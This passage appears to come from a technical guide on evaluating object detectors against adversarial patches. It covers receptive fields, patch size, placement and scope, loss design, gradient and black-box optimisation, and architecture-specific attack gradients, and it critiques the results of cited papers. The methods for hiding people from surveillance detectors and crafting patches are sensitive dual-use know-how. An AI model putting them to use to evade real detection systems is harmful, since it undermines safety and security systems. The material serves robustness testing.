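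Detectors use context because of the way convolutional layers build on one another. A 3 × 3 filter calculates each cell of its output from a 3 × 3 block of cells in the layer below, and each of those cells already summarises a block of pixels. The region of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. From one layer to the next, its width r grows according to

r_new = r_old + (k − 1) · s

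where k is the width of the filter and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer below. In the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, a cell of the last feature map has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. The 3 × 3 window of the region proposal network adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, which gives the 228-pixel window mentioned earlier.

A patch outside an anchor's window cannot change that anchor's score. In a 1000 × 600 image, a small patch in the corner cannot affect the scores of most anchors in this network, although boxes it triggers can still displace theirs from the list of proposals. Deeper networks usually have wider receptive fields. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) say in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that the receptive fields in YOLO and most other fast detectors span the whole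 image. Even then, a nearby patch usually has more influence than a distant one, because pixels in the middle of a receptive field affect the output through more connections than pixels at its edge.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a patch can hide objects through context alone. They attacked YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC with a 100 × 100 patch near the top-left corner of a 416 × 416 image, covering just under 6% of its area. They call this a "blindness" attack because it is meant to stop the detector from finding objects of one chosen class. For each class, they kept only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. They also removed false detections at the patch before calculating mAP, so that the patch could not lower the score just by being detected as an object.

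With a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white patch and a patch of random noise in the same place gave 76.33% and 76.20%, so the loss came from the optimised pattern. Saha and colleagues then made one universal patch per class, optimising it on half of the photographs and testing it on the other half. This lowered mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. The drop varied widely by class. AP fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes, but only from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables.

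Another experiment by Saha and colleagues supports the receptive-field explanation. They replaced the filters in the later layers of YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters. With k = 1 the formula above adds nothing, so the receptive field stops growing. The universal attack then had no effect (mAP was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it), but clean mAP fell by about 17 points. In a milder change, they penalised the detector during training for relying on parts of the image outside an object's box. This kept clean mAP at 76.09% and reduced the loss under attack from about 21 points to 11.

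These results show that a patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. Each result is a mean over 20 separate tests, one per class, with different patches and photographs, so it isn't the mAP of a detector attacked with one patch. If a single patch lowered one class's AP by 20.6 points and didn't affect the others, ordinary mAP would fall by about 1 point on PASCAL VOC and about a quarter of a point on COCO.

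Putting the patch in a corner doesn't guarantee that it lies on the background. Saha and colleagues had to discard 172 of 332 cat photographs because a cat overlapped the patch area. Keeping such photographs mixes the effect of covering the object with the patch's effect as context, while discarding them makes the test set different from the usual one.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the position of a DPatch makes no difference. They compared a patch fixed in the top-left corner with one placed at random, both aimed at the class "bike", and report an mAP of 25.14% for the fixed patch and 25.51% for the random one. (The average of their 20 class results for the fixed patch is 25.41%, so the gap may be even smaller.) However, they also trained the second patch at random positions, so each patch was tested the way it was trained. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a patch trained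 in the corner would still work elsewhere. An average over random positions also doesn't show whether a few of them were very good or very bad. The patch's size is uncertain too, since the paper gives it as 20 pixels in one place and 40 in another.

Placement can depend on the attack's aim. In a test of detectors for shops without staff, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, put patches meant to hide a product at a random place inside the product's box. For patches meant to create a false product, they used one per image and also varied its size, with a side from 5% to 28% of the image's side on a square image. Zhu and colleagues instead optimised the position. They built each patch from ten rectangles with adjustable positions and sizes, and softened the edges so that they could calculate gradients for these values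 too. This comes closer to the worst case for a given image than any fixed position, but the result applies only to that image.

### One patch per image, per class or for everything

The scope of a patch can be as narrow as a single photograph or as wide as all 80 COCO classes in photographs it was not trained on. Widening the scope can never improve the best result that optimisation could reach. If L(x, p) is the detector's loss on image x with patch p, then for n images

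(1/n) Σ max_p L(x_i, p) ≥ (1/n) max_p Σ L(x_i, p)

The left side uses the best patch for each image, while the right side uses one patch for all images. Suppose the best patch for a street scene raises the loss by 10 on the street scene and by 2 on a kitchen scene, while the best patch for the kitchen raises it by 9 on the kitchen and by 3 on the street. Using each patch on its own image raises the loss by 9.5 on average, while using either patch on both images raises it by 6. A different patch optimized for both images might do better than 6 but cannot exceed 9.5.

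A 40 × 40 colour patch has 4,800 adjustable values. An attacker who makes a new patch for each image can set all of them to suit that image, whereas a universal patch uses the same values for the whole dataset. A universal patch also tends to be less effective on new images, because part of its pattern fits details specific to its training images.

Hingun and colleagues measured how much attack success drops when one patch must work on more signs. They tested detectors adversarially trained on patched signs, comparing one 10 × 10 inch patch per class of sign with a separate patch for each sign. Among the signs a detector finds without the patch, their success rate is the share it misses or mislabels with the patch.

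| Detector | Success, per class | Success, per sign | Clean mAP | mAP, per class | mAP, per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 59.3% |
| YOLOF (one-stage) | 17.7% | 28.2% | 58.5% | 51.3% | 46.5% |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% | 65.7% | 75.1% | 63.7% |

Separate patches raised the success rate by 10 to 11 percentage points on the first two detectors and by 2.6 on DINO. The per-class patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 0.3 points, while the separate patches lowered it by 6.7. DINO's mAP rose with the per-class patch, and Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to the patches in its training.

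The true gap may be larger, because the separate patches had only 100 iterations each, compared with 1,000 for a per-class patch. The runs were kept short because even 100 iterations per patch took about a week on one graphics processor. The per-class figure of 17.7% for YOLOF also matches a different attack method in the paper's detailed results, which list 12.7% for the method used in the main experiments. All these detectors had been hardened against patches, so the gap on ordinary detectors could be quite different.

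In the blindness attacks, by contrast, per-image and per-class patches both lowered average precision by about 20.6 points. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns the best possible patches. Saha and colleagues stopped each per-image attack after at most 250 iterations. They trained the per-class patches for 100 passes with ten iterations per photograph, or 68,000 iterations for the 68 aeroplane photographs. The two tests also used different sets of photographs. With enough time, an attacker could start from the per-class patch and improve it for each image.

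The untargeted DPatch had an even wider scope, covering all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, yet it removed nearly all of Faster R-CNN's mAP. A wide scope probably weakens a patch very little when the same effect works on every image. If the patch draws the detector's proposals away from whatever objects are present, it doesn't need a different pattern for dogs and buses. Saha and colleagues prevented much of this effect by attacking only the probability of the chosen class, not YOLOv2's objectness score.

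Some classes may also be harder than others to hide with a single pattern. Teli and Oh found people the hardest of five COCO classes, but they used noise over the whole image, and their measures of success make the ranking difficult to interpret. They selected COCO training photographs in which Faster R-CNN had found at least one object of the class. They then added the noise and counted the share of photographs with any detection left above a confidence of 0.7, and the average number of such detections per photograph. Both measures make classes that appear in groups look more resistant. The noise has to hide every person in a crowd before the photograph counts as a success, whereas a stop sign often stands alone. Teli and Oh also do not describe separate test photographs, so the results may come from the images used to optimise the noise.

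The blindness attacks provide a partial check, since AP accounts for the number of objects. The universal patches of Saha and colleagues lowered AP by 10 points for people and 19 for cars on PASCAL VOC. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, AP fell by 17.5 points for people and 27 for cars. People were therefore harder to hide than cars in these tests too, but dining tables, sofas, bottles and chairs all lost less AP than people did.

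When a patch is meant for all COCO classes and the loss is a sum over objects, people contribute about 30% of the terms but have a weight of only 1.25% in mAP. The optimisation may then concentrate on a class that hardly affects the score. Choosing training photographs so that the classes appear about equally often reduces this mismatch.

### What to state with the result

The table lists the details needed to interpret a drop in mAP or repeat the test. The last column gives them for Saha and colleagues' universal patches.

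| Limit | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Width and height in pixels, with the image size at that stage; share of the image or object; number of patches per image | One 100 × 100 patch in a 416 × 416 image, just under 6% of its area |
| Position | Coordinates or placement rule; whether the patch may cover objects; which photographs this excludes | Patch's top-left corner at pixel (5, 5); no photographs in which the attacked class overlaps the patch |
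| Scope | One patch per image, per class or for all classes; classes included in the mAP; photographs used for optimising and for testing | One patch per class, scored on that class only; half of the photographs for optimising and half for testing |

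## Optimising the patch: the loss, the update rule and random transformations

After fixing the patch's size, position and scope, the tester searches for the pixel values that most degrade the detector's output. The search resembles training a neural network, which adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the annotations. A patch attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels instead, usually to raise the loss.

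Lee and Kolter write the problem as

δ* = argmax_δ E_{(x, y) ~ D, t ~ T} [ J( h_θ( A(δ, x, t) ), y ) ]

Here δ is the patch, x an image from the dataset D, y its annotations, and t a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation. The function A transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, h_θ is the detector with weights θ, and J is the loss. E is the average over images and transformations. The solution is a universal patch, the single patch with the highest average loss. For an image-specific patch, D contains a single image.

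mAP does not appear in the formula. It depends on the ranking and matching of boxes, which change in jumps, so it provides no gradient to follow. The attacker has to optimise a smoother loss instead and check afterwards whether mAP fell with it. Some losses turn out to be poor substitutes, because a patch can improve them a great deal and hardly change mAP.

### One iteration

The optimisation repeats the same steps many thousands of times:

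1. Draw one or more training images.
2. For each image, draw a random size, rotation, brightness and position, apply them to the current patch, and paste the result over the image.
3. Run the detector on the patched images.
4. Compute the loss, usually from the raw outputs before non-maximum suppression.
5. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch. This is the gradient. The detector's weights and the rest of the image stay as they are.
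6. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that improves the loss.
7. Clip the values to the range that an image can hold, from 0 to 1.

Lee and Kolter combine the last two steps in the update

δ ← clip_[0,1]( δ + α · sign(∇_δ J) )

where ∇_δ J is the gradient and α the step size. Because of the sign function, every value moves by the same amount, up or down, however large or small its gradient. If α is 0.1 and a pixel's red value is 0.95, a positive gradient takes it to 1.05 and the clipping brings it back to 1. This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for making adversarial examples, except that here it climbs.

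The optimisation ran for 300,000 iterations. The step size began at 0.1, about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an image file, and shrank to just over one level by the end. Many other attacks use Adam instead of the sign step. Adam is a general-purpose optimiser that sets the size of each pixel's step from that pixel's recent gradients.

### Random transformations

Averaging over random transformations is a technique called expectation over transformation, which Lee and Kolter credit to Athalye and colleagues (2018). No computer can average over every possible angle and brightness, so the program draws new ones at each iteration and relies on the updates to average out. Every operation between the patch and the loss has to let the gradient through, as Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, point out. They made patches for people to hold in front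 of YOLOv2, a one-stage detector. A more recent attack on person detection, by Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, uses much the same procedure against YOLOv10. The ranges differ a good deal between the three papers:

| | Rotation in the image plane | Size | Position | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kolter | up to 10° each way | 80 to 120 pixels in a 416-pixel image | anywhere in the image | tilt up to 5°, brightness × 0.4 to 1.6 |
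| Thys and colleagues | up to 20° each way | random scaling | fixed spot on the person | noise, brightness, contrast |
| Bayer and colleagues | up to 30° each way | 0.3 to 0.6 of the box's shorter side | inside the person's box | colour, perspective |

A wide range of random transformations makes the patch more tolerant but usually weaker in any one setting because, as with universal patches, one pattern has to serve more situations. The search can also become harder. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) added random warps that imitate crumpled cloth. The resulting patch was weaker than the one without warps, both in image files and on printed posters, and the warps didn't help even on real shirts. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimising through such complicated transformations.

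A tester who measures COCO mAP on image files, with the patch always in the same corner, has little reason to train the patch for every angle and lighting condition. The extra tolerance would go unused, and the measured drop would understate how much a patch in that corner can lower mAP.

### A false annotation or the true ones

DPatch and the attack by Lee and Kolter both use the gradient of the detector's own training loss, but they calculate that loss against different annotations.

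Liu and colleagues define the untargeted DPatch as the patch that maximises the loss to the true classes and boxes. The training procedure they describe is different. They discard the image's annotations and write a single false one, a box exactly where the patch lies. The class label of this box is the target class in a targeted attack and 0 in an untargeted one. The optimiser then lowers the loss to this false annotation, ŷ:

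δ ← δ − α · ∇_δ J( h_θ( A(δ, x, t) ), ŷ )

So even the "untargeted" DPatch has a target, an output whose only box is at the patch. The DPatch paper doesn't explain the label 0. In its example, "person" is number 15, its place in the alphabetical list of PASCAL classes counting from 1, so 0 probably stands for the background.

Lee and Kolter maximise the detector's loss against the true annotations, so their untargeted patch can succeed by causing any kind of error.

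The tests of both methods used a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO, with images of 416 × 416 pixels. The figures are mAP50 on the whole validation set, counting every box with a confidence of at least 0.001.

| Test | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping, 120 × 120 patch fixed in the top-left corner | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 |
| Clipping, patch of 80 to 120 pixels at random positions | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |

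With clipping, DPatch lowered mAP50 by 15.8 points and Lee and Kolter's patch lowered it by 41.6. Lee and Kolter report that the clipped DPatch did only marginally more damage than a random image, but they give no figure for the random image. The "single digit" mAP in their conclusion comes from a stricter confidence threshold. Testing only with a weak attack can easily overstate a detector's robustness. This detector kept over 70% of its original mAP under DPatch, but only 25% under Lee and Kolter's patch of the same size.

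### Why clipping matters

Colour values in an image file lie between 0 and 255, and software usually rescales them to between 0 and 1. A network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so it can also process values outside this range, such as a red value of 8 or −3. Without clipping, an optimiser can keep pushing values further outside the range until the patch dominates everything the network computes nearby, but no image file, screen or printer can reproduce such a patch.

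According to Lee and Kolter, Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches to the valid range of pixel values. If so, the near-total loss of mAP they reported for Faster R-CNN and the comparisons of patch size and position in the DPatch paper came from patches that could not exist in any image. Those results would still show how the detector reacts to extreme inputs, but not how much damage a 40 × 40 pixel patch with valid pixel values can do.

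The two rows of the table differ in more than clipping. The clipped patches also had to work at random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels, and they were often smaller. Some of the rise from 0.25 to 13.8, and from 9.21 to 39.6, must come from these harder conditions. Testing a clipped patch fixed in the corner would have separated their effect from that of clipping.

### Why DPatch may stall

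Lee and Kolter suspect that the false annotation is the cause. YOLOv3 divides the image into grid cells and makes the cell at the centre of an annotated box responsible for detecting that object. If the only annotation is at the patch, one cell accounts for most of the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is already low, and continuing to detect the real objects adds little to it. The loss may still penalise the detector for reporting objects where the false annotation has none, but not for their classes or box positions.

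A rough calculation shows how small this penalty can be. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of this size. Suppose the loss averages the objectness penalty over all candidates marked as background, and ten real objects still have an objectness of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, each contributes −ln(0.1) = 2.3, but after averaging over more than 10,000 candidates, their combined contribution is only about 0.002. If the detector gives the patch itself an objectness of 0.1, that single box adds 2.3 to the loss. The optimiser will reduce the patch's term first, after which the loss can hardly fall any further. The strength of this effect depends on how the implementation weights these terms.

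With the true annotations, every cell responsible for a real object contributes to the loss, so hiding one more object always raises it.

The explanation fits Lee and Kolter's observation that YOLOv3 often detected the DPatch with high confidence and went on detecting everything else. But they didn't test the explanation separately, and their comparison also changes the update rule. As they write the two updates, DPatch moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, while their own method uses only the gradient's sign. They report that lower learning rates, other settings and random restarts didn't help DPatch much, which makes the loss the likelier cause. Running the false annotation with the sign update would settle the question.

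### Lowering the scores directly

The detector's training loss adds up errors in class, position and objectness. Many attacks instead lower only the scores that decide whether the detector keeps a box. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten patch methods, seven of which use only the objectness score, the class score or the product of the two. This kind of attack needs no human annotations. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on unpatched photographs to find the people, so any video or collection of images could serve as training data.

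They minimised the highest objectness score in the image,

L_obj = max(p_1, p_2, …, p_n)

where p_i is the probability that candidate box i contains an object. They also tried lowering the class score for "person", or the product of both scores, and compared the patches on INRIA photographs. Recall here is the share of people YOLOv2 still found at a fixed confidence threshold. It is 100% without a patch because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers.

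| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Lowering the class score worked poorly and tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One of the patches that lowered the product looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. A wrong label is at best a partial failure for someone trying to hide, but it counts as success in an untargeted attack measured by mAP. The ranking in the table therefore may not carry over to COCO mAP. Thys and colleagues do give another reason to prefer objectness, which is that a patch resembling one class works less well on detectors without that class.

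Taking the maximum has a drawback. Only the highest-scoring box supplies a gradient, although hundreds of candidates may lie on the same object. If the patch suppresses one of them, NMS simply keeps another. Wu, Lim and colleagues therefore add up a penalty over all the candidates:

L_obj = E Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)²

S_i is the raw score of candidate i, which is positive if the detector classifies the candidate as an object. A score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and any score of −1 or below adds nothing. The optimiser therefore concentrates on the most confident boxes and ignores candidates that are already far below the detection threshold. Their patch, trained on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0%, so most of the drop came from the pattern.

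It matters where such a loss stops penalising a score. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, use a similar penalty on the class scores,

L = Σ_i Σ_c max(0, f_i^c − t)

where f_i^c is the score of candidate i for class c, and t is the threshold above which the detector reports an object. The loss reaches zero when nothing is above the threshold, and the program then stops. On COCO images, thin grid patterns drawn across the objects removed every box in 100% of the tested images for YOLOv4, and in 61.5% for Faster R-CNN, while changing about 1% of the pixels. These were separate patterns for each image.

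This loss suits a test that counts reported boxes, but it could fail badly on mAP, which depends on the order of the scores. If t is 0.5 and the patch lowers every score to just below 0.5 without changing their order, the loss is zero, but mAP does not drop in a COCO evaluation that keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.001. To lower mAP, an attacker has to push the scores of correct boxes below those of false ones or below the evaluation's own cut-off.

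Score-based losses can also lower mAP without hiding any objects. Cao and colleagues explain that when a patch lowers the confidence of the well-fitting boxes, a looser box with moderate confidence may survive NMS instead. If that box is too loose to count as correct, mAP falls even though the detector still boxes part of the person. They compared two earlier patches on YOLOv3, using its detections on the clean images as ground truth. The T-SEA patch, which lowers only objectness, reduced mAP to 32%, while the CAP patch reduced it to 55%. However, CAP completely hid at least one person in 47% of the images, compared with 36% for T-SEA.

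Attacking only the box position also fails. When Cao and colleagues minimised just the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, the overlap fell to about 0.6 and the person remained detectable, even with a patch made for a single image. Their loss instead multiplies objectness, class score and overlap, so it is high only for boxes that score highly and are well placed.

YOLOv10 no longer produces an objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues lower its confidence in the class "person" instead. They use the raw score, before the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) takes the same approach with the highest raw class score. The sigmoid is almost flat when the detector is very sure, and its slope at a confidence of 0.99 is 25 times smaller than at 0.5. A loss computed after the sigmoid would therefore provide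 very little gradient for the boxes that are hardest to remove.

### Smoothing the patch

Left to itself, the optimiser often produces something like coloured static, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Many attacks discourage this by adding a total-variation term to the loss. Thys and colleagues define it as

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

where p_{i,j} is the pixel in row i and column j. A patch of one flat colour scores 0. In a black-and-white chequerboard with squares of one pixel, each pixel away from the edges adds √2, the highest possible amount for a single colour channel. Their full loss is

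L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

with weights α and β set by trial. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest colour a printer can produce.

A smooth patch survives printing, blurring and distance better than a noisy one because fine detail is lost first. Smoothing also has a digital use. Wu, Lim and colleagues store their patch at 250 × 150 pixels and shrink it to fit each person. Shrinking rarely uses some of the stored pixels, which would keep their random starting values without a small total-variation penalty that ties them to their neighbours.

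With a total-variation penalty, the optimiser may choose a smoother pattern even if it raises the detection score, and a large weight on the penalty can make the patch harmless. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a minimum of 0.1 for the term, so smoothing the patch beyond that point does not reduce the loss. Some recent work builds the smoothness into the patch. The Voronoi patches consist of flat-coloured cells and need no penalty, while *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) groups neighbouring pixels into areas of similar colour but also keeps the total-variation term.

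If the test uses only image files, the tester could reasonably leave out the smoothness and printability terms and report the stronger patch. Clipping is still necessary, because a penalty on impossible colours, such as the "validity" loss that Bayer and colleagues add, only discourages them. A few values may still lie outside the valid range unless the tester clips the finished patch before measuring mAP.

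### Searching without gradients

All these methods need the detector's gradients. If the attacker can only send images to the detector and read off the boxes and scores, they have to estimate the gradient by trial. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) present one such method, PatchBandit, in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*.

At each iteration, the program makes M copies of the current patch θ, adds different random noise ε_i to each, pastes them into the image and queries the detector. The reward r_i is the amount by which copy i lowers the confidence of the image's top class, the one the detector was surest of without the patch. The update is

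θ ← clip( θ + (η / M) Σ_i r̃_i ε_i )

where η is the step size and r̃_i is the reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Noise that helped more than average pulls the patch towards itself, and noise that helped less pushes it away. With enough copies the sum points roughly along the true gradient. Researchers call this natural evolution strategies.

PatchBandit also searches for the patch's position and size. It divides the image into a grid and predicts the reward of each position from simple features, such as the distance to the nearest annotated object and how textured the area is. It mostly tries the positions with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes tries others in case the predictions are wrong. If the reward stops improving, it enlarges the patch.

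An attack counts as successful if it lowers the top class's confidence by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. By this measure, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

The Faster R-CNN result needs checking, because the paper also gives a typical confidence drop of 0.075 for it. If nearly 90% of the images had a drop of at least 0.25, both the mean and the median would have to be higher than 0.075.

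PatchBandit's query count is also unclear. For YOLOv5, the text gives a median of 49 queries, but the main results table gives 1,079. For Faster R-CNN, one table gives 8 and another gives 177. Since 1,079 is 22 × 49 + 1 and 177 is 22 × 8 + 1, the smaller numbers are almost certainly iterations of 22 queries each, with one more query for the clean image. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an older method that used about 110,000, but with 1,079 queries the factor is about 100.

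That older method also produced a universal patch, so its attacker needs to make the 110,000 queries only once. PatchBandit makes a new patch for every image, so attacking the 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set at about 1,079 queries each would take more than five million queries. Random transformations add more, because the program also has to query the detector on the transformed views. With them, the median query count for YOLOv5 rose from 1,079 to 1,582, and the success rate hardly changed (79.3%).

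Success in this test is also weak evidence of a drop in mAP. The reward concerns one class per image, so an attack that removes the only dog from a crowded street scene counts as a complete success even if the detector still finds every person and car. An attacker could replace the reward with a score computed over all objects, but each query would still return only one number to guide changes to thousands of pixel values. With a white-box detector, a single backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value.

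### How a failed optimisation shows itself

A high mAP with the patch in place can mean that the detector is robust or that the patch was poorly optimised. The optimisation record often helps to distinguish between the two.

A loss that stops improving is the most obvious sign, but it has several possible causes. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) tried to remove every detection from one COCO photograph with patches of different sizes against YOLOv3. They used an empty list of annotations, so that any remaining box counted as an error. (Their experimental section speaks of maximising this loss, which would reward extra boxes. Elsewhere they describe minimising it, and that fits the results.)

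| Patch, in a 416 × 416 image | Step size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 0.01 | no boxes left after 7,000 epochs |
| 80 × 80 | 0.01 or 0.02 | some boxes left after 15,000 epochs |
| 80 × 80 | 0.5 | no boxes left after 5,000 epochs |
| 60 × 60 | 0.02 | four boxes left after 10,000 epochs |
| 60 × 60 | 0.5 | one box left after 10,000 epochs, no less confident after 100,000 |

With a larger step size, the 80-pixel patch got past what had seemed to be its limit. The 60-pixel patch may have been too small for this photograph, or it may have needed a different starting point. One photograph isn't enough to establish a general limit, but the results in the table are a good reason to try several step sizes before concluding that a patch is too small or a detector is robust.

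It also helps to track each part of the loss separately. When Liu and colleagues trained a DPatch with "bike" as the target class, the class loss fell to about zero after 100,000 iterations, but the box loss was still fairly high after 200,000. They considered the attack successful and saw no need to continue training. However, this patch lowered mAP far less than the one targeting "tv", whose box loss converged more easily. The unconverged box loss may well explain some of the difference.

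Another warning sign is a result that changes a lot with the random starting values. Lee and Kolter ran each optimisation five times and kept the best patch, because the search can get stuck in one of the loss's many local optima. This is sensible for an attacker, or for a tester looking for the worst case. But they don't report the other four results, so readers can't tell whether a single run would usually have come close. The best of five patches also seems slightly more effective than it is if the same images are used to choose it and to report its mAP. Bayer and colleagues instead average over four patches made with the same settings, which describes a typical run better but understates the worst case. A tester can easily report both the best result and the average.

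The clipped DPatch's failure is the easiest to overlook because its loss falls as it should. The detector becomes more confident that there is an object at the patch, but its boxes on the real objects stay where they were. To catch this, the tester can measure mAP on a few hundred held-out images at regular intervals and look at some of the detections. If the detector places a confident box on the patch but still detects the real objects around it, more iterations are unlikely to help, and the tester should change the loss.

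## How the attack differs between Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet

The training losses of Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet all add a class term and a box term. They differ in which candidate boxes they include and how much weight each box gets, so an attacker who raises the training loss gets a different gradient from each detector.

The class term is usually the cross-entropy −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The box term compares the four predicted corrections t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h with the correct ones. For an error e in one of them, all three papers use the smooth L1 loss:

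smoothL1(e) = 0.5 e² if |e| < 1, and |e| − 0.5 otherwise

Raising the class term can hide an object, mislabel it or create a false object on the background. Raising the box term can only displace boxes on real objects, because a background box has no correct position to compare it with. The box term also rises slowly at first, because the slope of 0.5 e² is e, so a box that already fits perfectly supplies no gradient.

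Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack that maximizes it can keep raising the loss on objects that are already hidden. Every tenfold cut in p_t adds 2.3 to the loss, but a cut from 0.9 to 0.09 probably hides an object, while a cut from 0.0001 to 0.00001 does nothing more to mAP. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) describe this problem for SSD in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*. The loss from one object, or from a class with many objects in the image, can grow until it dominates the total. In their example pictures, noise that raised the total loss left some objects detected. They therefore cap each object's loss and average within each class before averaging over the classes. They designed this for whole-image noise used to make detectors more robust, but it should suit a patch too, since mAP also gives every class equal weight.

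### Two places to fail in Faster R-CNN

The first stage of Faster R-CNN has its own loss. In the settings of Ren and colleagues it is

L_1 = (1/256) Σ −log p_t + (10/2400) Σ smoothL1(t − t*)

The first sum runs over 256 anchors sampled from the image, and the correct answer for each is simply "object" or "background". The second covers only the anchors on objects, with t the predicted corrections and t* the correct ones. An anchor has nearly the same weight in both terms (1/256 and 1/240). For each proposal that reaches the second stage, the loss is

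L_2 = −log p_u + smoothL1(t_u − v)

where u is the correct class, t_u the box correction for that class and v the correct one. The box term drops out if the proposal lies on background.

| Term the attacker raises | Effect | What may still save the object |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, object or background | Real objects fall down the list of proposals, or false regions push them off it | Another proposal on the same object |
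| First stage, box | Proposals shift away from the object | The second box correction |
| Second stage, class | The object gets a wrong label or counts as background | Another proposal with the right label |
| Second stage, box | The final box fits badly | A loose IoU threshold |

The "tv" DPatch of Liu and colleagues mainly targets the region proposals. They designed it to make Faster R-CNN treat the patch as the only valid region of interest, which would explain why it lowered AP in every class and not just for televisions.

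Displaced proposals do less harm, because the second stage corrects the box again. If an object is 100 pixels wide and the patch shifts its proposal 25 pixels to the right, the IoU is 75/125 = 0.6 and the region still contains three quarters of the object. The second stage can recognise the object, output t_x = −0.25 and move the box back. A shift of 60 pixels leaves an IoU of only 0.25. Fast R-CNN's training treats a proposal as an object only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the second stage has learned to classify such a region as background. For a purely sideways shift, the IoU falls below 0.5 once the shift exceeds about a third of the object's width.

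The usual way of training both stages of Faster R-CNN together ignores how the second-stage loss depends on the proposals' coordinates, and the step that keeps only a fixed number of proposals has no gradient. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of the second-stage loss to spoil the current proposals, but not to change which regions the first stage proposes. This may be why misleading only the classifier worked poorly for Huang and colleagues.

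In training mode, Detectron2 by default adds the annotated boxes to the list of proposals. If a tester computes the attack loss in this mode, the second stage always receives some perfectly placed regions, even if the patch has removed every real proposal. The tester then optimises the patch partly against regions that won't exist during the mAP measurement.

### SSD: few background boxes and a small image

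SSD makes all its predictions at once, so it has a single loss:

L = (1/N) [ Σ_objects −log p_t + Σ_background −log p_t + Σ_objects smoothL1(t − t*) ]

N is the number of default boxes matched to an object, usually those with an IoU above 0.5. The first and third sums run over these boxes. There is no second stage, so a displaced or false box goes straight to non-maximum suppression and can reach the output.

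The background sum includes only a small fraction of the background boxes. Only a handful of the 8,732 default boxes match an object, so the loss from the rest would far outweigh the loss from the matched boxes. To prevent this, the SSD paper uses hard-negative mining, which sorts the background boxes by their loss and keeps those with the highest loss, up to three for every matched box. If 12 boxes match an object, the sum includes at most 36 of the 8,720 background boxes.

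Hard-negative mining can help an untargeted attack because it keeps the background boxes that SSD is closest to classifying as objects, and confident false detections are the ones that lower average precision. But mining keeps three background boxes for each matched box, so if a photograph contains one small object that matches two default boxes, only six background boxes supply a gradient. A photograph without objects supplies no gradient, because the loss is set to zero. An attacker who wants false detections in such images can drop the mining and sum the loss over all the background boxes.

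Shrinking the image to SSD's small input size also removes some of the patch's detail. On a typical COCO photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, a 100 × 100 patch pasted before the resizing to 300 × 300 shrinks to about 47 × 63 pixels, which reduces its colour values from 30,000 to about 8,800. If the tester optimises the patch without the resizing step and then applies it before the resizing, the resizing may remove some of the pattern and make SSD look more robust than it is.

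The effect of input resolution is easy to mistake for that of architecture in published comparisons. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tested SSD at 300 × 300 pixels and Faster R-CNN at 1000 × 600 on PASCAL VOC. Their method of hardening detectors helped Faster R-CNN more than SSD, which they attribute to Faster R-CNN's higher input resolution.

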